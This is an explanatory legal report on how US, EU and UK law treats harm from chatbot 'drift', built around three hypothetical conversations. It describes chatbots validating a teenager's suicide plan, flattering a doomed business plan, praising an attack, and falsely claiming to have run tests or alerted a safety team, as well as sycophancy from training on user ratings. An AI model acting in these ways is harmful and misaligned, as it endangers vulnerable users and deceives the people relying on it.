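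So far the main dispute in Florida has been over which court should hear the case. OpenAI moved it to federal court on 2 July, arguing that one count depends on the federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act. Florida replied that it had brought only state claims. The federal judge, Aileen Cannon, had not ruled by 21 August. The case seems to have gone back since then, because Florida filed its September request in state court in Highlands County, according to WLRN's *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development* (2026). As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether OpenAI deceived consumers in any of these states.

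### Kentucky's suit against Character.AI

Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026, months before any state sued OpenAI. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* describes the complaint as a template that other states could adapt to their own consumer protection, privacy and children's online safety laws. Florida and the October group later took much the same approach against OpenAI, a larger company.

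Character.AI's bankruptcy affects Kentucky's lawsuit less than it affects families' lawsuits. The automatic pause on lawsuits has an exception for governments enforcing public safety and consumer protection laws, so Kentucky can generally continue its case and obtain an order about how the app operates. To collect a money judgment, though, it would have to file a claim in the bankruptcy, like the injured users.

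### Can the federal government override the states?

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies to explain how they test companion chatbots and limit harm to children. The companies included OpenAI, Character.AI, Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet. The FTC used its power to conduct studies, which usually lead to a report. It can't use a study to fine a company or override a state law.

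The FTC has since moved closer to enforcement. On the day the eight states sued, it reportedly sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands, each more than 50 pages long, for documents on security incidents, safeguards and marketing. Such demands can lead to a federal lawsuit, and the request for marketing documents suggests that the FTC may be considering a deception claim of its own.

The White House posed a more direct threat to state laws in December 2025, when an executive order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court on the grounds that they burden interstate commerce or violate the First Amendment. The order also threatened to withhold federal funds from some states. Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws Raise the Bar in Addressing AI Safety* explains that an executive order doesn't override state law the way an act of Congress can. The task force therefore has to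 persuade a judge. The order also told officials to propose a federal law that would override state AI rules, but not state child safety protections.

Congress does not appear to have passed any law that overrides state chatbot statutes. In November 2025, 36 attorneys general wrote to oppose a moratorium on state AI laws. Depending on its wording, a moratorium might not stop the suits against OpenAI, because the bans on deceptive advertising apply to all businesses and are not specific to AI.

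### Applying the state laws to the three conversations

The statutes fit conversation A best. If California's law covers the chatbot and the company knows the user is 16, it owes the teenager break reminders and a crisis referral. The company gave the referral at the start, but the later replies validated a suicide plan, which would support a claim that its protocol didn't work. The $1,000 minimum matters most if the teenager gets help in time, because an ordinary injury claim would then be worth little. The family would still have to show an actual injury resulting from the violation. It would also have to establish what counts as a violation, since the minimum might come to $12,000 if each of twelve dangerous replies counts separately, or $1,000 if the faulty protocol is a single violation.

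In New York, the family could not sue under the chatbot law, but it could bring an ordinary negligence or product liability claim. An attorney general in any of these states could use conversation A in a deception case, because the conversation contradicts an assurance that the chatbot keeps teenagers safe. The case might lead to a penalty and a court order, but probably not to compensation for the parents.

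The statutes give almost no protection to the user in conversation B, an adult who never mentions suicide and knows the chatbot is a machine. Neither California nor New York requires a company to interrupt praise for a bad business plan, however long the praise continues or however much the user spends. A deception claim has more support. Florida quotes Altman promoting GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket", and someone who had heard that might well trust the chatbot's opinion of an engine. Florida is also seeking restitution, but that normally returns only what a company took from its customers, which here means the subscription fees.

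Conversation C falls outside the duties. SB 243 requires nothing of the company when a chatbot praises an attack or a user talks about hurting someone else. The law lets any injured person sue, not just users, but the company has broken no duty that the stranger could sue over. A deception claim would also be difficult because the stranger never relied on the advertising. Public nuisance fits this case better because it covers harm to the community, including people who never used the product. If Florida or California won on that claim, a judge could order OpenAI to reduce the danger, but the stranger would still have to sue separately to recover medical costs.

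## Liability and regulation in the European Union

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product from 9 December 2026, a classification that Character.AI disputed in Florida and OpenAI still disputes in California. It lets people claim compensation for injuries from a defective product without proving that the manufacturer was careless. Each of the 27 member states has to pass its own law to put the directive into effect. Regulators can also fine providers that breach their duties under the AI Act and several older laws.

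No European court appears to have decided a claim over a suicide, delusion or attack blamed on a chatbot, so the legal texts are the main guide to how these rules apply to drift.

### Software is a product, but information is not

The directive covers commercially supplied software, whether it is installed or used through the cloud, and whether it is paid or free. It treats the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. A chatbot company is therefore unlikely to avoid the directive by calling its product a service.

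A chatbot company has a better argument in the Product Liability Directive's recitals, the introductory notes that guide its interpretation. The European Parliament and Council wrote there that information is not a product, and that the rules should not apply to the content of digital files such as e-books. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, took a similar view of the old law in 2021. An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

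A provider could argue that a chatbot's reply is advice like the newspaper's in the horseradish case. But a chatbot generates its words by running, while a newspaper prints what somebody wrote, and the recitals describe software as capable of causing damage "through its execution". A claim that safeguards failed by turn 200 is about how the software behaves, whereas a claim that one reply got a drug dose wrong is closer to the horseradish case. Judge Conway drew much the same line in Garcia, and the Court of Justice will eventually have to decide where it falls in Europe.

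### When a chatbot is defective

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety "that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. The standard is what the public at large may expect, not what a particular user expects. Judges must consider all the circumstances, including the factors listed in the article, several of which are relevant to drift.

Foreseeable use includes misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", and the recitals give children's behaviour as an example. That helps the family of a teenager who rewords a question after a refusal. Judges also consider the needs of the product's intended users, so a provider that accepts 13-year-olds has to make its chatbot safe enough for them.

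Another factor is a product's ability to keep learning after its release. A provider can argue that its model learns nothing during a conversation, because only the context grows, but this argument is weaker if the chatbot stores memories. The recitals go further than the article, since under them a company whose design allows a product to "develop unexpected behaviour" remains liable for the resulting harm. That phrase describes drift quite well, although the drafters were probably thinking of systems that retrain themselves.

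A defective product remains defective even if it carries a warning, so an on-screen notice that the chatbot makes mistakes is a weak defence. But the release of a safer model doesn't by itself prove that the old one was defective. A claimant who cites a newer model's better test results also needs other evidence, such as proof that the company could have switched on a safeguard at the time.

### Psychological harm counts, but lost money alone does not

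The directive provides compensation for death, personal injury, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. Personal injury includes "medically recognised damage to psychological health". According to the recitals, a medical professional must certify this damage, and it must affect the person's general health and potentially require treatment. Psychosis or severe depression would qualify, but weeks of distress or embarrassment without a diagnosis probably would not.

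This list is exhaustive, and the recitals expressly rule out liability for pure economic loss alone. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a French trade press article about companies that sell AI agents, sums up the result as liability for harm to people but not for lost money.

Once there is an injury, however, the manufacturer owes all the material losses that result from it. If the user in conversation B spent 20,000 euros while well and 40,000 after developing a mania that doctors later diagnosed, the user could attribute only the 40,000 to the illness. Recovering even that amount is uncertain, because the recitals give only medical costs, funeral costs and lost income as examples, and the provider would say that the chatbot's praise, rather than the illness, led to the spending.

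### Evidence, presumptions and defences

The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link. But the provider holds much of the evidence, and many European countries have nothing like American discovery, in which each side must hand over its relevant documents. Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the provider to disclose more. The court can also order the provider to compile new documents from its records. A family might ask for the safety scores from one teenager's chats and the company's own tests of long conversations. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets.

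Article 10 then lets the court presume some facts, unless the provider disproves them.

| What the claimant shows | What the court presumes | Possible use in a drift case |
|---|---|---|
| The provider failed to disclose evidence as required | Defect | The company withholds its tests of long conversations |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this harm | Defect | A breach of the AI Act, if the court treats the relevant article as a product safety rule |
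| An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the harm | Defect | A chatbot helps a suicidal child to hide a plan |
| The product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect | Causation | A suicide follows the failure of suicide safeguards |
| Proof is excessively difficult, and the defect or the causal link is likely | Defect, causation or both | The claim depends on the inner workings of a model |

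The last presumption may help claimants most. German judges, for example, normally can't treat a fact as proven while they have reasonable doubt about it. A 60% chance that safe replies would have prevented a suicide would not meet that standard, but it might well count as "likely" under the presumption. The recitals mention machine learning as an example of complex technology, and claimants don't have to explain how the model works to show that proof is too difficult.

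The presumption that a harm is typical of a defect is less useful for now, because courts are supposed to base it mainly on similar cases and there are none in Europe.

A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product's release. The directive removes this defence when the defect results from software, a software update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. A cloud chatbot remains in the provider's control for as long as it runs.

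The provider can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Courts judge this by the most advanced knowledge available anywhere, even if the company did not have it. The argument is very hard to sustain for a chatbot released after August 2025, when OpenAI admitted that safeguards can weaken in long conversations. The provider cannot use its terms of use to limit its liability. A court can reduce compensation if the injured person was also at fault, as it might for an adult who repeatedly and deliberately bypassed the safeguards.

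### Which chatbots the new rules reach

The directive covers products that reach the EU market after 8 December 2026. Older summaries, including the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, give the cut-off as 9 December, but Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that a later correction moved it by a day. Products released earlier stay under the 1985 directive, which doesn't mention software, so lawyers can still dispute whether a chatbot is a product. The date of release, not the date of the harm, determines which directive applies, so a death in 2028 could fall under the old rules if the chatbot had not changed much since November 2026.

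If a manufacturer substantially modifies a product, the law treats the result as a new product from that date, and the recitals apply this to software updates. Where product safety law has no test of its own for substantial modification, the change must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its original risk assessment, and it must create or increase a hazard. A small fix would not restart the time limit for claims. A provider might argue that even a major upgrade would not restart it, because the provider always planned to upgrade. The claimant could respond that a model with its own name, release date and safety report is a new product in its own right.

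The member states are moving at different speeds. In August, Reed Smith counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven that had taken only first steps and five with no known progress. Germany has since finished too. Its parliament passed the law on 8 October and published it on 27 October, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), a blog post by an Austrian software maker. Austria had only a ministry draft by 4 December.

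If a country misses the deadline, its residents can't enforce the directive directly against a private company. Its courts must still interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as possible, and victims may be able to sue the state for being late.

National laws will still differ in some ways after every country has implemented the directive. Reed Smith reports that Finland will not allow the defence that the defect was undiscoverable. Finland and Sweden also propose applying the presumptions at a lower threshold than "excessive" difficulty, which may conflict with the directive's ban on stricter or looser national rules.

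### What is left for national fault law: the German example

A claimant who can't use the directive has to rely on national law, which usually means proving fault. The Commission tried to make this easier in 2022 by proposing an AI Liability Directive. It would have let courts presume, under certain conditions, that a company's fault had caused the output of its AI system. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. In October 2026 Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, while centre-right members said that the AI Act was enough, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. The Italian member Brando Benifei also discussed the gaps left by the withdrawal with Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*

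Section 823 of the German Civil Code makes anyone who carelessly injures another person's life, body, health, freedom or property pay for the damage. Injury to health includes mental illness. Since a 1968 case about a contaminated chicken vaccine, German courts have required the manufacturer of a defective product to prove that it was not careless. They also require manufacturers to monitor their products after release and respond to dangers they discover. A provider that learned its safeguards were failing in long conversations and did nothing for a year would be in a weak position, even if its chatbot predated the new directive.

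Section 823 does not protect savings, and Section 826 protects them only against someone who causes the loss intentionally and in an immoral way. German courts used Section 826 to compensate owners of Volkswagen diesel cars with software designed to cheat emissions tests. To rely on it, the user in conversation B would have to prove that people at the company knew customers would probably lose money in this way and accepted it, not just that the company trained its chatbot carelessly.

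The user might do better in contract law, which does compensate lost money. Under German law, a company that breaches a contract has to show that it was not at fault. But the breach is hard to prove, because a company selling a chatbot subscription promises access to a chatbot, not sound investment advice, and under Section 675 of the Civil Code, merely giving someone advice doesn't create liability for the results. Advertising that presented the chatbot as an expert would help the user's case.

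### The AI Act's bans on manipulation and exploitation

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Article 5 bans a short list of practices, and two of the bans could cover drift. The bans took effect on 2 February 2025, according to Justine Radel-Cormann of the European Audiovisual Observatory. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* gives the maximum fine as 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

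The manipulation ban in Article 5(1)(a) has four elements. The system must use subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques. The techniques must have the objective or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The person must take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. That decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or someone else.

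The last three elements fit the worst cases of drift. A chatbot that answers every doubt with a new reason to believe impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision. Significant harm can be physical, psychological or financial, so the Act covers losses that the Product Liability Directive excludes. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* lists factors for judging whether harm is significant, including its intensity, duration and reversibility and the vulnerability of those affected. Losing 60,000 euros and a job would probably be significant harm for most people.

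The first element is the difficult one, because "purposefully" suggests an intent to manipulate. But the Act's recitals state that the provider need not have intended the harm. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission's guidelines also include techniques that "objectively aim" to influence behaviour, although incidental manipulation may fall outside the ban under certain conditions. The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* gives the example of a well-being chatbot that can breach the ban by steering users into dangerous habits, such as exercising without rest, even if the provider never intended this.

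The guidelines also recognise that a model can learn to manipulate because its training rewarded human approval. OpenAI gave a similar explanation for the sycophancy of its April 2025 GPT-4o update, which it attributed partly to a training signal based on users' ratings. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, so it could argue that the manipulation was incidental. A company that saw the same pattern for months and did not correct it would find this harder to argue.

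A regulator could avoid the "purposefully" requirement by relying on deception. According to Freshfields' summary of the guidelines, a deceptive technique presents false or misleading information with the objective or effect of deceiving people. A chatbot that says it has run simulations when it hasn't, or that it has alerted a safety team when it can't, deceives people regardless of what the company intended. The complaints by Allan Brooks and the family of Zane Shamblin describe false statements of this kind.

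Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a "specific social or economic situation". It also requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, but no particular technique. *AI Therapy under the EU AI Act*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, points out that the ban depends on a system's objective or effect, not its intended purpose. It can therefore cover a general-purpose chatbot that nobody marketed as therapy, and behaviour that the provider did not intend.

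The Act still requires the system to "exploit" the vulnerability. A chatbot that flatters a teenager the same way it flatters a 50-year-old is arguably not exploiting the teenager's age. The best counterargument is that flattery works better on teenagers, and a company that admits them knows this. The counterargument is stronger when the chatbot uses stored memories about a particular child.

The list of vulnerabilities is also narrow. A serious long-term mental illness can be a disability, but loneliness alone is neither a disability nor, on an ordinary reading, a social or economic situation. *Ethical and Legal complexities of regulating companion chatbots* argues that some vulnerabilities only emerge through the interaction, and that the AI Act is poorly suited to harms that develop over time and without clear intent. For example, a user may be well at turn 1 and deluded by turn 300. The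 Act doesn't explicitly require the vulnerability to exist before the conversation starts, but the categories of age and economic situation suggest that its drafters assumed it would.

Unintended drift can therefore meet the Article 5 test, most plausibly when the chatbot deceives an adult or harms a child and the company already knew about the problem. A regulator may still hesitate to act, because the Act bans whole systems rather than single conversations, and a chatbot that fails one user in a thousand helps many of the others. A company with serious safeguards would have a good case that the remaining failures were incidental. No authority appears to have applied either ban to a chatbot that drifted.

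*Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), a paper from the European consumers' organisation BEUC, asks for the Act to recognise psychological damage from dependency and emotional manipulation without requiring physical harm. Article 5 as written does not require physical harm. The paper's complaint that enforcement is poorly suited to psychological harm is more convincing, because dependency is harder for a regulator to identify than a death.

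### Transparency, serious incidents and the 2026 omnibus

Article 50 of the AI Act requires companies to design chatbots so that people know they are talking to an AI system, unless this is obvious. That would help a user if a companion character has convinced them that it is human. Like the reminders in New York, it does nothing for a user who knows that the chatbot is software but still believes what it says.

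Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, must also test their models, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these models. A serious incident includes one that leads "directly or indirectly" to a person's death or serious harm to their health. On its face, this covers a suicide to which a chatbot contributed. Under the code of practice that many large providers have signed, a company must file its first report on a death within ten days of learning that its model may have been involved. These reports go to regulators, not families, and a company that denies any causal link might not file one.

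Under the same code, companies should also decide who is responsible for what. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) divides these responsibilities into risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. A clear owner for sycophancy might have helped OpenAI catch the faulty GPT-4o update before its release. But the code mainly addresses large-scale risks. Its category of harmful manipulation covers distorting the beliefs of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions, so a spiral involving one inventor falls outside it.

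Stanciuc reports that the AI omnibus, a package of amendments adopted in 2026, pared back the Act and delayed a core part of it. The main delay concerns high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants or assess creditworthiness. An ordinary chatbot rarely falls in that category, so the delay makes little difference to conversations A, B and C. The two bans in Article 5 remain. So far the Commission has concentrated on other dangers. For example, its investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic concerns hacking by their agents.

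### Platform, consumer and privacy law

The Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online intermediaries, such as social networks that host what other people post. A standalone chatbot writes its own replies and shows them to one person, so most of the DSA doesn't fit it. Character.AI is a partial exception because its users publish characters for others to talk to, so it looks more like a platform.

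ChatGPT may come under the DSA as a search engine. Services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU face the strictest rules once the Commission designates them. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search feature in the EU for the six months to September 2025. At the start of 2026 the Commission was still assessing whether to designate ChatGPT. Designation would oblige OpenAI to assess and reduce risks to minors and to people's physical and mental well-being, with fines of up to 6% of turnover for breaches. The company could argue that these duties apply only to the search feature, which would exclude most of the conversations relevant to this report, such as those in which a teenager describes suicidal thoughts without searching the web.

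The 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading and aggressive practices that distort consumers' economic decisions. If a practice is foreseeably likely to affect a group that is vulnerable because of age, infirmity or credulity, a court judges it by its effect on the average member of that group. A companion app that uses guilt to stop someone cancelling could well breach the directive. So could a chatbot that uses an imaginary discovery to sell a subscription, as ChatGPT allegedly did with Brooks.

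Since 2022 consumers have also been able to claim damages for unfair practices, and the directive doesn't exclude purely financial losses, so it is one of the few EU rules that might help the user in conversation B. But it only covers practices connected with selling or supplying a product. Paying for a chatbot subscription clearly has that connection and quitting a job doesn't, while it is doubtful whether buying engine parts from another company does.

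In June 2025, Italy's competition authority opened a consumer-law case against DeepSeek, a Chinese provider, for not warning users clearly enough that its chatbot could invent information. It closed the case after DeepSeek promised better warnings. Such warnings are a sensible remedy for wrong factual answers but a weak one for a delusional spiral, because the chatbot can talk the user out of any doubt, as ChatGPT allegedly did with Brooks.

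Italy's data protection authority took stronger action over Replika, the companion app that Jaswant Singh Chail used. In February 2023 it ordered the company, Luka, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. It fined Luka 5 million euros in April 2025. The authority found that Luka had lacked a proper legal basis for using the data and had no effective age check, although it claimed to exclude minors. The order shows that a regulator can act quickly when it doesn't have to prove that anyone was hurt. But the violations concerned data and age checks, and a chatbot that meets those requirements can still drift toward harmful content.

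The planned Digital Fairness Act could fill some of these gaps by updating consumer law to address manipulative and addictive design. The Commission scheduled its proposal for late 2026. Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text, which often takes years, so claimants cannot rely on the act now.

### What European courts have decided about chatbots

European judgments on chatbots concern other kinds of harm. In September 2025, a Hamburg court ordered xAI to stop its chatbot, Grok, from repeating a false claim about the funding of Campact, a campaign group. In November 2025, a Munich court held that OpenAI, not the user who typed the prompt, was responsible when ChatGPT reproduced copyrighted song lyrics.

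Both courts treated the company as responsible for its chatbot's output. Neither had to decide whether words had caused an injury, and neither decision binds other judges. Still, a provider facing a claim over a suicide will find it harder to persuade a German court that the replies came from the user or from no one.

The death of the Belgian man known as Pierre has led to no reported judgment. Money may be one reason for the lack of injury cases. A German court typically awards a bereaved parent about 10,000 euros for grief, plus costs such as the funeral, and the losing side usually pays both sides' legal fees. In the US, a jury can award millions, and lawyers often work for a share of the award.

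### Applying the EU rules to the three conversations

Assume that all three users live in Germany and that the chatbot came out after 8 December 2026.

Conversation A gives rise to the strongest claim under the new product rules. The public can expect a chatbot that accepts 16-year-olds not to help one of them hide a suicide plan, and the early helpline referrals show that the software could recognise the danger. If the company denies that its replies made a difference, the family can ask for the company's records and argue that causation is at least likely. A teenager who survives with injuries can claim treatment costs and compensation for pain. If the teenager dies, the parents receive modest sums for their grief. They receive more if they become ill themselves, because Germany's highest civil court relaxed its rules on such claims in 2022. A teenager who gets help in time can claim compensation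 only if a doctor certifies psychological damage. A regulator could also investigate under Article 5(1)(b), because age is one of the listed vulnerabilities.

The user in conversation B probably recovers little. Without a diagnosis, the 60,000 euros is pure economic loss and falls outside both the product rules and Section 823. The contract claim fails unless the provider promised reliable advice. An unfair-practices claim could recover the subscription fees, and perhaps more if a court takes a broad view of which decisions count. The AI Act treats financial loss as harm, so a regulator could fine the company if the chatbot reported tests it had never run. A breach of Article 5 might also support a private claim, because Section 823 also makes people liable for breaking laws that protect others, and this part of the section can cover lost money. No German court appears to have decided whether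 Article 5 is such a law.

In conversation C, the injured stranger is in a better legal position than in the United States in one respect. The product rules protect anyone injured by a defective product, and the company can't reduce what it owes by pointing to a third party's act. If a defect in the chatbot helped cause the stranger's losses of 100,000 euros, the company owes the full amount, even if the attacker deserves most of the blame. The company can then try to recover a share from the attacker.

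The stranger must prove that the chatbot was defective and that the defect contributed to the attack, which is as hard in the United States as in the EU. Free speech is a smaller obstacle in the EU, because European human rights law allows proportionate limits on speech that incites violence. The manipulation ban also covers harm to "another person", so a regulator could act on the stranger's injury. The regulator would have to rely on manipulation or deception rather than exploitation, because the user's only known vulnerability was loneliness.

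## Liability and regulation in the United Kingdom

People harmed by a chatbot in Great Britain still depend on a 1987 statute and the law of negligence, as the EU's new product liability rules do not apply there. The Online Safety Act 2023, Britain's main law on harmful online content, does not cover many private conversations with chatbots. Ministers and the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, have proposed ways to fill these gaps, but none had become law by 8 December 2026.

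### Why Ofcom could investigate X but not the Grok app

The Online Safety Act applies to services where users share content with each other, services that search more than one website or database, and services that publish pornography. According to Ofcom, the Act does not cover a chatbot that only lets people interact with the chatbot itself, does not search multiple websites or databases, and cannot generate pornography.

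In January 2026 people were using Grok, xAI's chatbot, to create sexual deepfakes of real people, including children, and share them on the social network X. Ofcom opened an investigation into X on 12 January. On 3 February, Ofcom (2026) announced that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images on the separate Grok app, because the app had made them without searching the internet and users were not sharing them with each other through it. Ofcom could only examine whether xAI's age checks kept children away from pornography. *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (Ofcom, 2026) was still open in October, when Ofcom narrowed it to X's duties on illegal content.

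Even when the Act covers a service, it doesn't cover everything the chatbot writes. ChatGPT can search the web, which brings part of it within the Act, but the main duties apply only to content that users share with each other or encounter through search results. If ChatGPT answers a suicidal teenager without searching, that reply is outside those duties, even if ChatGPT searched the web for an earlier reply.

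It is less clear how the Act treats services like Character.AI, where users create chatbots for other people. In November 2024 Ofcom told providers that any text these chatbots produce is user-generated content, which the Act regulates. Rei-Anderson (2026) doubts this in *Grokking the Online Safety Act*, because the Act defines user-generated content as something another user may encounter through the service. Nobody else normally sees a private chat, so Rei-Anderson's reading seems closer to the Act's wording.

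### What Parliament has changed so far

In February 2026 the UK government promised to "move fast to shut a legal loophole" and make all chatbot providers follow the Act's duties on illegal content. RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026) describes how the House of Lords went further on 18 March, approving amendments that would have made it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to develop or supply a chatbot that produced certain content. For adult users, the offence covered content promoting terrorism, violence or threats to national security or public safety. For under-18s, it also covered content encouraging suicide, self-injury or eating disorders.

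The government preferred regulation to prosecution. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 became law on 29 April. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026) lists new offences under the Act, such as those covering tools that generate child abuse images or fake intimate images. The list has no general offence of supplying an unsafe chatbot, so the Lords' proposal appears to have failed.

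For ordinary chatbot conversations, the Act only gives ministers a power to make rules later. A new section 216A of the Online Safety Act lets them extend that Act to reduce harm from illegal AI-generated content, or from people using AI to commit or facilitate "priority offences", which include terrorism, fraud and assisting suicide. The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026, which became law on the same day, added section 214A. It lets ministers require particular services to keep out children below a certain age or restrict features for them.

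On 8 December the government opened a seven-week consultation on using the first power. It proposes a new category of AI services under Ofcom's supervision and is asking how, rather than whether, to close the gap, according to Reuters' *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026). The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) adds that the consultation covers image, video and audio generators and tools that act on a user's behalf.

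| Measure | Status on 8 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Online Safety Act duties for user-to-user, search and pornography services | In force |
| Power to extend the Act to other AI services (section 216A) | Ministers have the power but have not used it |
| Power to restrict children's access to services or features (section 214A) | Ministers have the power and must lay regulations by a statutory deadline in 2027 |
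| Illegal-content duties for standalone chatbots | Proposed; consultation closes on 26 January 2027, with regulations due later that year |
| Crime of supplying an unsafe chatbot | Approved by the Lords, but apparently not in the final Act |
| Strict liability for standalone software | Provisional Law Commission proposal; final report due in late 2027 |

Once the new duties apply, a provider will have to assess the risk that its chatbot produces illegal content and take steps to reduce that risk. Ofcom will be able to fine providers that fail to do so up to £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

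### Encouraging suicide is a crime only if someone intends it

In England and Wales, the Suicide Act 1961 makes it a crime to do something that is intended to encourage or assist suicide and capable of doing so. The maximum sentence is 14 years, and the offence can be committed even if no one attempts suicide. The Online Safety Act created a similar offence of encouraging serious self-harm.

A chatbot is not a legal person and can't commit a crime, so a prosecutor would have to prove that somebody at the company had the required intention. Engineers who train a model to be agreeable don't intend its users to die. A company that knows its safeguards weaken in long conversations is aware of a risk, but that is not the same as intending the result. English juries may infer intention when a defendant knew a result was virtually certain, and a prosecutor might argue that a company with 900 million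 users knows some of them will receive a harmful reply. A court would probably reject that argument, since it would turn a rare, unwanted failure into a crime simply because the service was large.

The offence of encouraging terrorism, in the Terrorism Act 2006, is broader because recklessness is enough. But it covers statements published to members of the public, and a private reply to one user fits that description poorly. After talking to the Islamic State character on Character.AI, Jonathan Hall also concluded that it was hard to identify anyone who could be legally responsible for what a chatbot wrote.

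Scotland has no equivalent of the Suicide Act offence. A Scottish prosecutor would have to use a general crime such as culpable homicide, which requires proof that the company's conduct caused a death. The terrorism offence applies throughout the UK.

### Would the new duties reach drift?

The need for intention also affects the regulation of chatbots. Under section 192 of the Online Safety Act, a provider should treat content as illegal if it has reasonable grounds to infer that all the elements of an offence are present, including the state of mind. For content from a bot, the provider has to consider the state of mind of the person assumed to control it. This works for someone who runs a network of fake accounts. For ChatGPT, that person would be OpenAI, which doesn't intend to encourage suicide. If ministers extend the existing duties without changing this test, a reply that encourages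 suicide might not count as illegal content. They could avoid the problem by having providers judge the words as if a person had written them with the necessary intention.

Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* treats material encouraging suicide or self-harm as dangerous but legal, and therefore outside the new power, while the government describes it as illegal. The descriptions may differ because the same sentence can be legal or illegal, depending on whether anyone intended it to encourage suicide.

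The second part of the power covers people who use AI to commit or facilitate priority offences. It avoids the difficulty because the user's own intention can be enough. A user who plans a terrorist attack with a chatbot's help commits a priority offence even if nobody at the company intended it. But suicide is not a crime, so the teenager in conversation A commits no offence that a chatbot could facilitate.

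Much of what a drifting chatbot writes, such as praise for a hopeless invention or a claim that someone's brother doesn't understand them, would be lawful under any test. Rei-Anderson also points out that the Act's risk assessments focus on how easily, quickly and widely content can spread, which matters little when only one person reads it. That part of the Act would be fairly easy to rewrite. Deciding how much of a private conversation a provider should monitor is harder, because the checks most likely to detect drift are also the most intrusive.

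Services already within the Online Safety Act must protect children from content that encourages suicide, whether or not it is criminal. The new power to regulate AI services covers only illegal content and offences, so ministers can't simply use it to extend this protection to standalone chatbots. They would have to use their separate power over children's access, for example to set age limits, curfews or time limits. *UK moves to bring standalone AI chatbots under Online Safety Act* (The News International, 2026) mentions plans to ban sexual chatbot conversations with minors and require breaks for under-18s. Ofcom found that 81% of online children use chatbots, so such rules would affect millions of families. But a compulsory break doesn't change what the chatbot writes when the teenager returns, and none of these rules would protect the adults in conversations B and C.

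### Would a provider owe users a duty of care?

In a new kind of case, British courts look for an established duty of care and extend it in small steps to similar situations. The UK Supreme Court explained in Robinson v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire (2018) that courts do this rather than work out a duty from first principles each time. The best starting point for a chatbot claim is the manufacturer's duty not to injure its customers, which dates from the Scottish case Donoghue v Stevenson (1932).

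In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a legal industry group, published *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (Lavy, Munden and colleagues), a statement on how existing law applies to AI. It covers only harm that nobody caused deliberately, and says there is "no conceptual reason" why negligence could not apply. The statement doesn't bind judges, but Mishcon de Reya expects courts to consider it (*AI and liability*, 2026).

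According to Deka Chambers' *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026), the developer of software that reads medical scans may owe a duty if it knew or should have known that errors were likely, that radiologists would find them hard to detect and that they would cause harm. A similar argument could apply to chatbot drift. OpenAI has admitted that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations, and someone in a delusional spiral is much less able than a radiologist to spot a mistake.

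But unlike a chatbot, the scanning software has a single purpose. According to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026), the taskforce thinks that developers of narrow applications may often owe duties, while developers of general-purpose models will usually be less exposed to liability when harm comes from other people's unforeseeable or inadequately tested uses. OpenAI can't rely much on this distinction for ChatGPT, because it both develops the model and runs the chatbot. It also couldn't easily argue that conversations about suicide are unforeseeable, because it has published estimates of how many users have them.

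The distinction would help a company that only licenses its model to a companion app. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, criticised large AI developers' freedom to pass liability on to businesses that use their systems. Those businesses often have fewer resources and are worse placed to prevent harm. The committee is more pessimistic about existing law than the taskforce is, but the two bodies address different problems. A family can have a sound legal claim against a small app company and still recover nothing if the company has no money.

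As in the United States, a claimant would have a stronger case over chatbot replies that made the user's situation worse than over a failure to get the user help, because British law rarely requires anyone to rescue a stranger.

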